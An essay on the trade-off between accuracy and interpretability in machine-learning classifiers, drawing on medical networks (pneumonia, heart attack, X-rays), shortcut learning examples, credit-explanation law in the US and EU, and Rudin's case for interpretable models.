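The comparison with medicines deserves to be taken seriously, but most classifiers are not tested as thoroughly as drugs. A drug trial usually assigns treatments at random, proceeds in stages and stops if too many patients are harmed. Doctors keep reporting side effects after approval. Classifiers are usually tested on cases set aside at random from a single collection. This is a much weaker test, more like trying a drug on the patients of a single clinic and checking only whether the records match.

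Caruana objected that people may not notice the faults in a test unless they can see what the model has learned. He had worked on a neural network that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers were not confident in the network despite its high test accuracy, because a more readable model trained on the same data had learned an alarming rule about asthma.

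In a talk the following year, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, Caruana said that the most accurate models usually weren't very intelligible and the most intelligible ones were usually less accurate. Breiman had started from much the same belief, but he took it as a reason to choose the accurate model, while Caruana took it as a limit on how accurate a model hospitals could safely use. Some writers on medicine still draw Breiman's conclusion. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard note that several authors have recently warned that making medical AI more interpretable is likely to reduce its accuracy.

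### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The best-known example of a classifier that passed its test for the wrong reason is probably fictional. In the usual version, researchers train a neural network for the US Army to spot tanks hidden among trees. It classifies every photograph in the test set correctly, but does no better than chance when the Pentagon tries it on new ones. The researchers then realize that the network had learned to recognize the weather, because they had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days.

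In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern collected dozens of retellings of the tank story from the early 1990s onward. The retellings differ on nearly everything, including whether the tanks were American or Soviet and whether the sunny photos were the ones with tanks or the ones without. None leads back to a report of the experiment. Gwern's best guess is that the story grew out of a question asked by Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist. Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles in about 1963 on a network that detected tanks, and suggesting that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

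Laveen Kanal and a colleague did build a layered classifier at about that time to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the reports. An earlier report from the project describes a step that removed the overall brightness of the image. If this was the system Fredkin heard about, it probably didn't have the flaw.

Another favorite example, a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, did exist, but the researchers had deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice.

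The horse classifier is a better case because nobody planned it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test accuracy. For each decision, the researchers made a heatmap of how much each pixel had contributed. For some horse pictures, one classifier's heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, where a line of text named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and it was distinctive of horses in this collection. Apparently nobody had noticed this during years of research on these images.

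The researchers confirmed this by experiment. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the classifier's confidence in the label "horse" fell sharply. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classification changed from "car" to "horse".

The classifier that relied on the tag used an older technique called Fisher vectors, though people often tell this as a story about neural networks. The neural network relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected it. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the Fisher vector classifier would probably fail to detect horses in the real world. That seems too strong, because four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag and the classifier also relied on other cues, such as riders or wooden show-jumping hurdles.

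The neural network had a different fault. It accepted only square images, so a program padded the others, and the network had learned to recognize airplanes partly from the plain blue borders that resulted. When the researchers padded the images differently, its predictions changed considerably. They had missed this when looking through heatmaps by hand, and found it only with a program that grouped similar heatmaps and showed that the network had several distinct ways of recognizing an airplane.

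Such faults matter more in medicine. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from different hospital systems. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on new X-rays from the hospitals used for training. Networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. This information helps predict pneumonia if the disease is much more common in one place. In these data, about a third of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another.

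Suppose a test set has 1,000 X-rays from each of two such hospitals, and 340 from the first and 10 from the second show pneumonia. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every X-ray from the first hospital as riskier than every X-ray from the second would have an area under the ROC curve of 0.79, but it would do no better than chance within either hospital.

### Would better test data be enough?

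LeCun's side could reply that these were bad tests. If the horse pictures in the test set had come from another source, the tag would have been missing and the error rate would have risen. Zech and colleagues found that their networks did worse elsewhere by testing them there, and did not need to explain any single decision. Breiman had accepted much the same point from Hoadley, who warned that good results on a test sample do not guarantee good results later, because "things do change". Breiman proposed collecting data in the new setting and building the model from those data.

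Testing on data from another source is probably the most useful precaution here, and it can also show that a fault is limited. Gwern cites a 2011 comparison of image collections in which a classifier trained to recognize cars in one collection was 57% accurate there and 36% accurate on another. The drop is large, but the classifier had clearly learned something about cars.

However, a new test set reveals a false cue only if the cue is missing from it or points to the wrong answer. New photographs would have the same blue borders, because the same program would pad them, and most airplanes would still have sky behind them. Someone would have to think of changing the padding, which is hard without knowing that the network uses it. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an explanation can sometimes expose such a fault from a single test image. That is an advantage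 over collecting thousands of new images, although someone still has to examine an image in which the fault appears.

The asthma rule is an even harder case for the reply. The doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data, so new patients treated the same way would have confirmed it. A larger test set would therefore have made the researchers more confident in the model, even though they were right not to trust it.

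Explanations do not replace tests. Lee and colleagues want interpretation to count as a form of evaluation, but only if it produces claims that others can reproduce and that could turn out to be false. The heatmap of the horse picture only suggested that the classifier was using the tag. Researchers confirmed this by adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, which the classifier then labeled a horse.

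## Who asked for explanations anyway, and what did they get?

The people who asked for explanations were often those who had to act on a classifier's output, such as doctors, or those affected by it, such as loan applicants. Doctors who asked were often told that an accurate network didn't need to be explained. Before back-propagation became popular, Congress had already required American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit.

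### A network that did better than the doctors

William Baxt's heart-attack network made about as strong a case for accuracy as anyone could have wanted in 1991. It used 20 pieces of information, drawn from the patient's history, symptoms, physical examination and electrocardiogram. Baxt had already developed the network and now tried it on 331 patients with chest pain at one hospital. A systematic review, *Applications of machine learning to undifferentiated chest pain in the emergency department*, gives the results:

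| | Sensitivity (share of heart attacks detected) | Specificity (share of other patients correctly cleared) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 97.2% | 96.2% |
| Physicians | 77.7% | 84.7% |

The percentages imply that 36 of the patients were having a heart attack. The network missed one of them and the physicians missed eight. The network raised 11 false alarms, compared with 45 for the physicians.

Baxt and colleagues got similar results with 1,070 patients in 1996, again at a single hospital. A year later, Kennedy and colleagues tested another network on patients from outside the hospital where they had developed it. The network was right 73.6% of the time, compared with 65.1% for physicians and 82.4% for a blood test for myoglobin, a protein released by damaged muscle. A doctor with access to the blood test therefore had little reason to use the network.

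Baxt also wanted to know how the first network reached its diagnoses. In *A Neural Network Trained to Identify the Presence of Myocardial Infarction* (1994), he traced the two peaks in his histograms to the patients' other findings. Some of the associations the network used differed from what medical schools teach.

A doctor could take such an association as a discovery or as a quirk of one hospital's patients. High accuracy at the same hospital doesn't show which it is, because a quirk would improve accuracy there too. Networks that read X-rays later gained accuracy this way, from cues about which hospital an image came from.

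### Wyatt's objections, and his change of mind

Hart and Wyatt were already writing about neural networks as medical black boxes in 1990. In 1995, Jeremy Wyatt questioned the networks' accuracy as well. He wrote that their advocates claimed accuracy as the main advantage, but that a neural network had come first on only one of 22 datasets in the StatLog project. Traditional statistical methods had come first on 15, including all three medical ones.

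Dybowski and Gant quote this passage, but add the StatLog editors' verdict that networks, used with care, were the best or nearly the best in almost every case. Both statements can be true, because Wyatt's count includes losses as small as a tenth of a percentage point. That makes it a poor measure of how good networks were. It does show that a doctor could often have used a more familiar model without giving up any accuracy, and in those cases the network had no advantage in accuracy to make up for its lack of explanation.

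Dybowski and Gant think the need for an explanation depends on what the network is used for. Doctors will generally approve of using a statistical model for prediction if extensive tests show that it predicts well and someone keeps monitoring it. Dybowski and Gant see no reason to treat a neural network differently. But a researcher who hopes to learn something about a disease needs an explanation, because nobody can learn anything from the network's weights until someone extracts rules from them.

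*Neural computation in medicine* (Dybowski, 2000) describes rule extraction and networks built from fuzzy rules as responses to clinicians who would not use a predictive model they could not interpret, however accurate it was.

By 2001, Wyatt had softened his position. In *Artificial neural networks*, a chapter on the practical obstacles, Gant, Rodway and Wyatt write that it is "probably of no consequence" that networks are black boxes, because people accept human decision-makers who cannot easily define their reasons. An experienced pathologist recognizes the important features of a specimen at once, and the explanation is often a rationalization produced afterwards.

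However, the same chapter's list of requirements for predictive tools includes an "explicit model with explanations" for tools that guide the tests or treatment of individual patients. This is hard to reconcile with the first statement. Perhaps the difference is that the chapter mainly recommends networks for sifting data, with a person making the decision.

Gant and colleagues searched the medical literature from January 1993 to March 2000 and found 3,101 articles on neural networks, but concluded that at most one described doctors using a network's output to care for patients. Over a longer period, other researchers had published 68 randomized trials of computer reminders and other decision aids, but none of the aids was a neural network.

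Gant and colleagues attribute this more to the law and the lack of any body to approve and monitor networks than to opacity. English courts compare a doctor's mistake with what other competent doctors might reasonably have done. A network trained for one specific task has no comparable networks to judge it against, so a hospital that relied on its mistaken answer might not have this defense.

The one exception they knew of was PAPNET, which searched cervical smears for cells that might be cancerous. It showed pictures of the most abnormal areas to a pathologist, who made the diagnosis. The pathologist didn't need to know why PAPNET had picked a cell, because they could examine the cell themselves, though this didn't help with the cells it failed to pick. PAPNET performed well but disappeared from the market after complaints about its price, a marketing campaign that offended American pathologists,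 and the liquidation of the company.

### Medicine's own black boxes

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the fullest reply to these objections in 2019. He noted that doctors have used lithium to stabilize patients' moods for half a century, though nobody is sure why it works. Yann LeCun had made much the same point about aspirin, but London also argued that trusting explanations has harmed patients.

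Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, for example, because of a theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. People also expected large doses of vitamins to help prevent disease. Researchers tested beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying more often than those who were not.

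London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where doctors know little about causes. A general preference for simpler models would be a "lethal prejudice" without evidence that some other benefit makes up for their lower accuracy.

The examples show that even a plausible theory needs to be tested in a trial, but they are weaker evidence against explanations of classifiers. Testing the theory of cancer behind radical mastectomy took years. An explanation of a classifier is a claim about a computer program, so anyone with access to the program can test it in an afternoon by changing the inputs.

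London's conditions are also demanding. Developers would have to test a system on several datasets and then compare it with standard care in a prospective trial. Doctors could use it only for the exact task on which it had passed these tests, as with a drug approved for one disease. Nearly all the networks that Gant and colleagues surveyed would have failed this standard, whether or not they came with explanations.

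Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at MIT, makes a similar comparison in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*. She points out that doctors rely on magnetic resonance imaging without really understanding how it works. That is true, but physicists and engineers do understand it, so if a scan shows a strange shadow, a hospital can call someone who knows how the machine produces one. When a deep network gives a strange result, the people who built it may not understand it any better than the doctor does.

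In the same article, Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School is most concerned that people don't really know how good the new models are. He worries more about their rates of false positives and false negatives over time than about what is inside them.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Caruana's pneumonia network is the standard example of a neural network that passed its tests but that its own developers considered too dangerous to use. The plan in the 1990s was for hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The network was the most accurate model, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

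Another program had learned if-then rules from the same data, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients.

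In a hypothetical example, 5% of patients with asthma die if they get intensive care and 20% die if they don't, while 10% of other patients die. The records include only asthma patients who got intensive care, so an accurate model will rank asthma patients as being at lower risk than the others. If the hospitals then start sending low-risk patients home, deaths among 1,000 asthma patients could rise from 50 to 200.

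The network had presumably learned the same pattern as the rules. Its developers could have corrected for asthma, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had spotted. They recommended using logistic regression with patients instead, because they could read its weights and change any that looked wrong.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with data on 14,199 pneumonia patients and 46 inputs. They used additive models, which learn a separate curve for each input and add up the curves' heights to get the log-odds of death. Unlike a weight in logistic regression, a curve can bend, so the risk can stay flat until a certain age and then climb. One version also included terms for selected pairs of inputs, and a person can view each of these terms as a colored map.

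| Model | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |

The additive models also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but this time anyone could see it in the asthma term and delete or redraw that term. The result also suggests that the hospitals would not have lost any accuracy by using these models, though a later section discusses whether this holds for other problems.

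The 2015 table had no neural network. The old network scored 0.86 and the best additive model scored 0.858, but in different experiments. Logistic regression scored 0.77 in the earlier experiment and 0.843 in the 2015 one, so something other than the type of model must have changed a good deal. These numbers therefore don't show that the additive model had caught up with the network.

London, by contrast, argues that the network made no mistake, because asthma patients really were less likely to die under standard care. The network predicted the risk of death under that care, while the researchers wanted to know the risk without special treatment. Every patient's outcome in the records depends partly on treatment, so deleting the asthma term corrects only one of the distortions.

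This diagnosis seems right. London's remedy is to work out in advance which questions a dataset can be used to answer, and to use the model only for those. But the researchers realized that their data were unsuited to their question only after they had read the asthma rule. Reading a model won't reveal every such problem, and a doctor may well overlook a distortion that matches their expectations, but here it revealed the problem with almost no effort and before anyone was sent home.

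### Loans, jobs and Dix's warning

Alan Dix, a British computer scientist, was more concerned about people who, unlike doctors, can't overrule a classifier. In *Human Issues in the use of Pattern Recognition Techniques*, Dix (1991) notes that companies were already using neural networks to vet credit applications, and imagines a clerk who has to answer an angry phone call from someone the network turned down.

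Applicants who are told only that a computer rejected them have nothing to respond to. But if the clerk can say that the reason was once falling $500 behind on a mortgage, the applicant might answer that the lender was sending its letters to the wrong address at the time. The clerk doesn't need to understand the whole network to give this explanation, only which facts mattered in that case.

Dix also saw a danger to the public. Some British credit companies had been blacklisting addresses, so people could be refused a loan because a previous occupant had defaulted. The practice caused controversy, and officials condemned it. Dix argued that nobody could have attacked the practice if a neural network had been doing it, because it would have been spread across the weights instead of written down as a rule.

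Hiring raises the same problem. Dix points out that keeping applicants' race and sex from a network isn't enough to prevent discrimination, because the network can use closely related facts instead. British courts were already dealing with this kind of indirect discrimination by human employers.

Even facts loosely related to an applicant's sex can predict it well when combined. Suppose a network has five facts about each applicant, each of which predicts the applicant's sex correctly 70% of the time. If the facts are otherwise unrelated, the majority prediction is right about 84% of the time. A network could therefore come close to sorting applicants by sex, while an explanation of any one decision listed a few harmless-looking facts about hobbies or past jobs.

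Some people told Dix that a network which discriminates may be "right", because sex may help to predict performance. He answers that society has decided not to allow such decisions even when the prediction is good. So a more accurate network doesn't solve the problem, and may make it worse if it is better at finding facts related to sex.

Dix overstates how well a network would hide an unfair practice. Someone with access to it could submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the address, and count how often the decision changes. They could also compare the rates at which it accepts men and women. Neither test requires inspecting the network's weights, and both can reveal discrimination that no explanation of a single decision would show. But a rejected applicant doesn't have that access, and sees only one decision and whatever reasons the company chooses to give.

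Dix acknowledges that the older methods weren't much better. Employers were already choosing staff with statistical aptitude tests that the tests' designers considered unsuitable for the purpose. A decision tree can show exactly how it reached a decision, but the explanation might be that the applicant is $200 overdrawn and was born on a Tuesday, which wouldn't tell the applicant why those facts should matter.

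### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. A rejected applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons, and the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on the regulation adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

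For lenders who used a scorecard, which awards points for each fact and adds them up, this was easy. The commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points with the average for people who just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 120:

| | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| Time at current address | 20 | 30 | 10 |
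| Income | 40 | 48 | 8 |
| Total | 75 | 123 | 48 |

The lender would list the payment record first, then the time at the address. The commentary allows the lender to compare the applicant with all applicants instead of those who barely passed, which can change the order of the reasons. In the letter, the lender has to name the factors but doesn't have to explain how or why they counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable. The lender must disclose a factor that was a principal reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, which would include Dix's Tuesday birthday.

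The method works because a scorecard adds up separate contributions. A neural network has no points to compare, and the obvious substitute is to change one fact at a time and see whether the decision improves. Suppose that a network refuses anyone who has either recent arrears or a new job, and that an applicant has both. Changing either fact alone doesn't help the applicant, because the other is still enough for a refusal, so the test misses both reasons.

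Shapley values average the effect of changing each fact over every order in which the facts could change, so they would attribute half of the rejection to each fact. This is sensible, but it depends on the choice of averaging, and the applicant couldn't learn from it that fixing one problem alone won't get them the loan.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of the rule, addressed complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it told lenders that they could not use an algorithm so complex that they couldn't give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it told them not to pick the nearest item from its sample list if that wasn't the actual reason. Circulars are guidance and not law. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which contain no exception for complex models, so it would remain even if the bureau withdrew the circulars.

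### The European right to an explanation

In Europe, people argued for years over whether the law gave them a right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *The coming of age of interpretable and explainable machine learning models*, Lisboa, Saralajew and colleagues (2023) described how some scholars read this as a right to an explanation and others soon questioned that reading. They noted that courts had barely tested the rules.

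The Court of Justice answered much of this in February 2025, in the case of the Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract (C-203/22). It held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. An algorithm alone doesn't count as an explanation, and the company can't refuse to give one simply by citing trade secrets. If it believes an explanation would reveal them, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

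Lisboa and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a decision may be opaque: the company keeps its method secret, only specialists can follow the method, or nobody can interpret it. The ruling deals directly with the first two. It is less clear how a company should state the principles behind a network that its own engineers can't interpret. A rule extracted from the network might be enough, but the Court did not say how faithful to the network it would have to be.

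Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to ask an organization that used a high-risk AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The systems that the Act classes as high-risk include many of those used in credit scoring and hiring. The right covers decisions that are based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects, if the person affected considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It can apply even when a human made the final decision, whereas the data protection rules on automated decisions mainly cover those made without meaningful human involvement.

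The Act as adopted in 2024 made Article 86 applicable from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules on high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring. The proposal did not change the date of Article 86, but it postponed the provisions that define a high-risk system, and it is hard to see how anyone could rely on the right without them.

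The three laws ask for different things:

| Law | What the person should receive |
|---|---|
| US credit rules | The main factors that led to the refusal |
| EU data protection law | How the company used their data to reach the result |
| Article 86 of the EU AI Act | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

All of these are local explanations. A lender could satisfy the American rule with a few words about each factor, but that would probably not satisfy the Court of Justice. None of the laws requires the company to publish a network's weights, and publishing them would help few applicants.

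### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

A law can require explanations because people are owed them, but hospitals usually want them to help doctors make better decisions. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that an explanation can make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions, even if it only approximates the black box. Experiments have only weakly supported the claim about accuracy.

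In one of the larger studies, published by Jabbour and colleagues in 2023, 457 American clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. On their own, they were right 73.0% of the time. Compared with that baseline, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw a reasonably good model's predictions, and by 4.4 points when they saw the predictions with heatmaps of the chest X-ray.

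Other predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points when shown alone and by 9.1 points when shown with heatmaps, a difference that could have been due to chance. Explanations are supposed to be most useful when a model is wrong, but the heatmaps hardly helped. They highlighted parts of the image that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have alerted the clinicians to the bias.

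In 2025, Nicolson and colleagues asked clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The clinicians were off by 23.5 days on average when they worked alone and by 15.7 days when they saw a model's prediction. Adding an explanation reduced the average error to 14.3 days, but this further improvement was not statistically significant. The effect of the explanations varied widely between clinicians, and some did worse with them than without them.

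Explanations seem to make people follow advice more. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) describes an experiment in which 63 doctors decided how much blood to order before an operation, then saw a program's advice and could change their minds. On average, doctors who saw only the advice moved halfway toward it. Those who also saw a chart of Shapley values moved 61% of the way, and those who saw the chart and an explanation in clinical terms moved 73%.

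Explanations that persuade a doctor to follow a program's advice are an improvement only if the advice is better than the doctor's own judgment. Suppose a doctor and a program disagree about 20 yes-or-no cases out of 100, and each is right about 10 of them. If explanations persuade the doctor to give way every time, the doctor will be more confident in the program but no more accurate than before. To help, an explanation has to be more convincing when the program is right than when it is wrong. Zachary Lipton told Undark that people had been looking at the "pretty pictures" and picking the one that looked like what they wanted to see. Choosing explanations that way would have the opposite effect.

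Anna Goldenberg, who was developing a model to predict cardiac arrests in a children's hospital, told Undark that clinicians want to know how a system's decisions would compare with their own, and don't need to know exactly how it works. They try it on some cases and then decide whether to trust it. TREPAN also tests a network on cases, but here the doctor chooses the cases and draws the conclusions.

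All three experiments measured how explanations affect the person using the classifier, but Dix's loan applicant wanted to say that the letters had gone to the wrong address. If one applicant in 200 has such a correction and the lender accepts it, the lender's overall accuracy rises by at most half a percentage point. An experiment with a few hundred decisions would probably miss that gain, even though the correction decides whether that applicant gets the loan.

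## Must an accurate classifier be hard to explain?

Lenders and hospitals have to choose between explanations and accuracy only if people can't understand the most accurate classifier for their problem. Breiman believed that accuracy and simplicity generally conflict, but in the comparisons of the 1990s, the most accurate kind of classifier depended heavily on the data and was sometimes also the easiest to understand.

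### StatLog's error rates

Michie and colleagues give error rates on new cases for every procedure in the StatLog project. The tree program C4.5, logistic regression and a multilayer perceptron finished in a different order on each of these four datasets:

| Problem | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Multilayer perceptron | Always choosing the most common class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle radiators | 0.10% | 3.83% | 0.43% | 20.8% |
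| Diabetes | 27.0% | 22.3% | 24.8% | 35.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 14.9% | 8.6% | 8.0% | 90.0% |
| Printed letters | 13.2% | 23.4% | 32.7% | 96.0% |

The shuttle data suit decision trees because the cases form separate clusters, and the boundaries between them are mostly cutoffs on single measurements. A tree with nine leaves classifies all but 19 of the 58,000 cases correctly, so accuracy and simplicity do not conflict here. They do not conflict on the diabetes data either. None of the more than 20 procedures did well, and the best was logistic regression with eight familiar inputs.

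On the digits, the tree was the least accurate of the three and also hard to read, since the StatLog trees for this problem typically had 700 to 1,000 nodes. Michie and colleagues suggest that trees perform poorly when the information is spread over many inputs. On the letters, the tree beat the network by almost 20 percentage points, but this is weak evidence about networks in general, because this one got 32.3% of even its training cases wrong. The winning tree would not have helped a reader much, since all the accurate trees for this problem were large.

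Sometimes a smaller tree was also more accurate. On an Australian credit dataset, a program whose trees averaged fewer than six nodes had the lowest error of any procedure, 13.1%. Two other programs built trees of around 70 nodes and got 18.1% of cases wrong. The bank's data had coded labels to protect confidentiality, so an outsider could follow the small tree without knowing what any of its tests meant. On the problem of where to cut joined handwriting into letters, the smaller tree was less accurate. A tree with 26 nodes was wrong 4.5% of the time, and one with more than 3,000 nodes was wrong 3.4% of the time.

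### How far one attribute can go

Holte (1993) simplified much further in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*. The program, 1R, makes one rule for each attribute and keeps the rule with the fewest training errors. For example, a rule might divide patients into three age ranges and assign a class to each. Holte compared 1R with an early version of C4.5 on 16 datasets, randomly splitting each dataset into training and test cases 25 times.

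On average, 1R's accuracy was 5.7 percentage points lower. Two datasets account for much of this gap, which averaged 3.1 points on the other 14. Few people at the time would have expected a rule based on a single attribute to come so close.

Some of these gaps are small because there was little to learn. In one breast cancer dataset, always choosing the more common class was right 70.3% of the time, compared with 68.7% for 1R and 72.0% for C4.5. Other small gaps could matter a good deal. In a mushroom dataset, 1R was right 98.4% of the time and C4.5's decision tree made no mistakes, so the tree would be the safer choice for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

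1R did worst on a dataset of chess positions, where it was right 67.6% of the time and C4.5 was right 99.2% of the time. Nearly all the attributes of these positions have only two values, and no single attribute comes close to determining the outcome of the game. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, later reported that adding a second level of tests to a tree raised accuracy on the chess positions from 66.1% to 86.9%. On four of 15 datasets, including chess and DNA splice junctions, the second level clearly added more accuracy than the first, and on four others it made the tree slightly less accurate. Holte recommends starting with the simplest rules and trying more complex ones only if the simple ones prove unacceptable, because nobody can tell in advance how well a simple rule will work.

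### Hand and Friedman on small gains

The statistician David Hand made a broader claim, that much of the apparent progress in classification was an illusion. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, took ten datasets at random and compared the best published error rate for each with that of linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that classifies cases by a weighted sum of their inputs. Hand calculated how much of the possible improvement the old method achieved:

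(default error − linear error)/(default error − best error)

The default error is the error from always choosing the most common class. The answer was at least 85% in all ten datasets. The last two columns below give other ways to compare the same error rates, for six of the ten:

| Problem | Default error | Linear error | Best error | Hand's measure | Linear error ÷ best error | Extra mistakes per 1,000 cases |
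|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image segmentation | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% | 5.9 | 69 |
| Satellite images | 75.8% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 89% | 1.9 | 75 |
| Vehicle silhouettes | 75.0% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 88% | 1.5 | 71 |
| DNA splice junctions | 47.5% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 95% | 1.7 | 24 |
| Diabetes | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% | 1.1 | 23 |
| Breast cancer | 34.5% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 96% | 1.5 | 12 |

Friedman (2006) replied in *Comment* that the ratio of the error rates is what matters, and that in more than half of Hand's datasets the linear method made at least 45% more errors. If a program that reads ZIP codes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to handle the misdirected mail. In *Rejoinder*, Hand accepted this example and agreed that the field had advanced substantially.

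Friedman seems right about how much the extra errors matter. The linear method gains a lot on Hand's measure from beating a rule that nobody would use. It scores higher on image segmentation than on diabetes, although choosing it for image segmentation causes three times as many extra mistakes. However, as Friedman acknowledges, the best published result is often the luckiest of many attempts, so the gaps between that result and the linear method are probably somewhat too large.

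Hand also argued that small gains in accuracy may disappear in practice, because the cases a classifier is later used on differ from those it was trained on, and because people often define the classes somewhat arbitrarily. If a bank changes what it counts as a bad debt, an advantage of one percentage point under the old definition may no longer matter. Friedman agreed that these problems were common but saw no reason why older methods should handle them better, since most newer methods have a setting that limits how closely they fit the training data.

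The three largest gaps are all in data from images. On each of the other seven datasets, including the four not listed here, the linear method made at most 24 extra mistakes per 1,000 cases.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She finds that complex classifiers often do no better than simple ones when data are structured and have meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of late payments. Rudin therefore argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use inherently interpretable models, which are simple or structured enough to be their own explanations.

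Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County, Florida, this list of rules was about as accurate:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
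- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS learned the list by minimizing

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

The user chooses λ, the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the training error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is hard in general, but CORELS found it for these data in under a minute.

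The list is a good argument against buying COMPAS, but it is not evidence about neural networks. COMPAS is a black box because the company keeps it secret, not because it is complicated. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that it would apparently be interpretable if the company published it.

In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organizers told entrants to build a black box that predicted who would default on a loan, and then to explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an interpretable additive model and won one of the prizes. Rudin reports that interpretable models and explained black boxes performed equally well on these data.

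Rudin also argues that comparisons on fixed datasets underrate interpretable models, because people who can read a model can find mistakes in the data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Correcting and reprocessing the data after reading the results led to a much larger improvement.

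Rudin has several objections to post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after training. One is that "Explanations must be wrong", because an explanation that always agreed with the black box could replace it. Another is that an explanation can match the black box's predictions while using different variables. The news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in these data.

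The first objection holds against rules meant to replace the whole network, but not against every explanation of a single decision. The rules that Thrun proved, for instance, are never wrong about the network, though they cover only some cases and can't replace it. The ProPublica example is more troubling because it shows how easily people mistake a summary of a model's outputs for a description of its calculations.

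Complicated models also make user errors more likely. If a clerk enters 130 answers on each form, with a 1% chance of a typing error in each answer, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. A judge using the short list needs only age, sex and the number of prior offenses, and can see that the list leaves out how serious the current charge is. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves this out too, and many judges may not know it.

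### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Rudin's examples could be lucky. A more general reason to expect accurate simple models comes from Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models of a given kind whose training error is within some margin θ of the lowest achievable:

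training error ≤ lowest training error + θ

If this set is large, it may well include a model that is simple. Semenova and colleagues make this precise by imagining that the simple models are a random sample of all the models under consideration. If a share r of all models are nearly optimal and m of them are simple, the chance that at least one simple model is nearly optimal is at least

1 − (1 − r)^m

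The chance that 459 simple models include at least one nearly optimal model is 99% if one model in 100 is nearly optimal, 37% if one in 1,000 is, and about 4% if one in 10,000 is.

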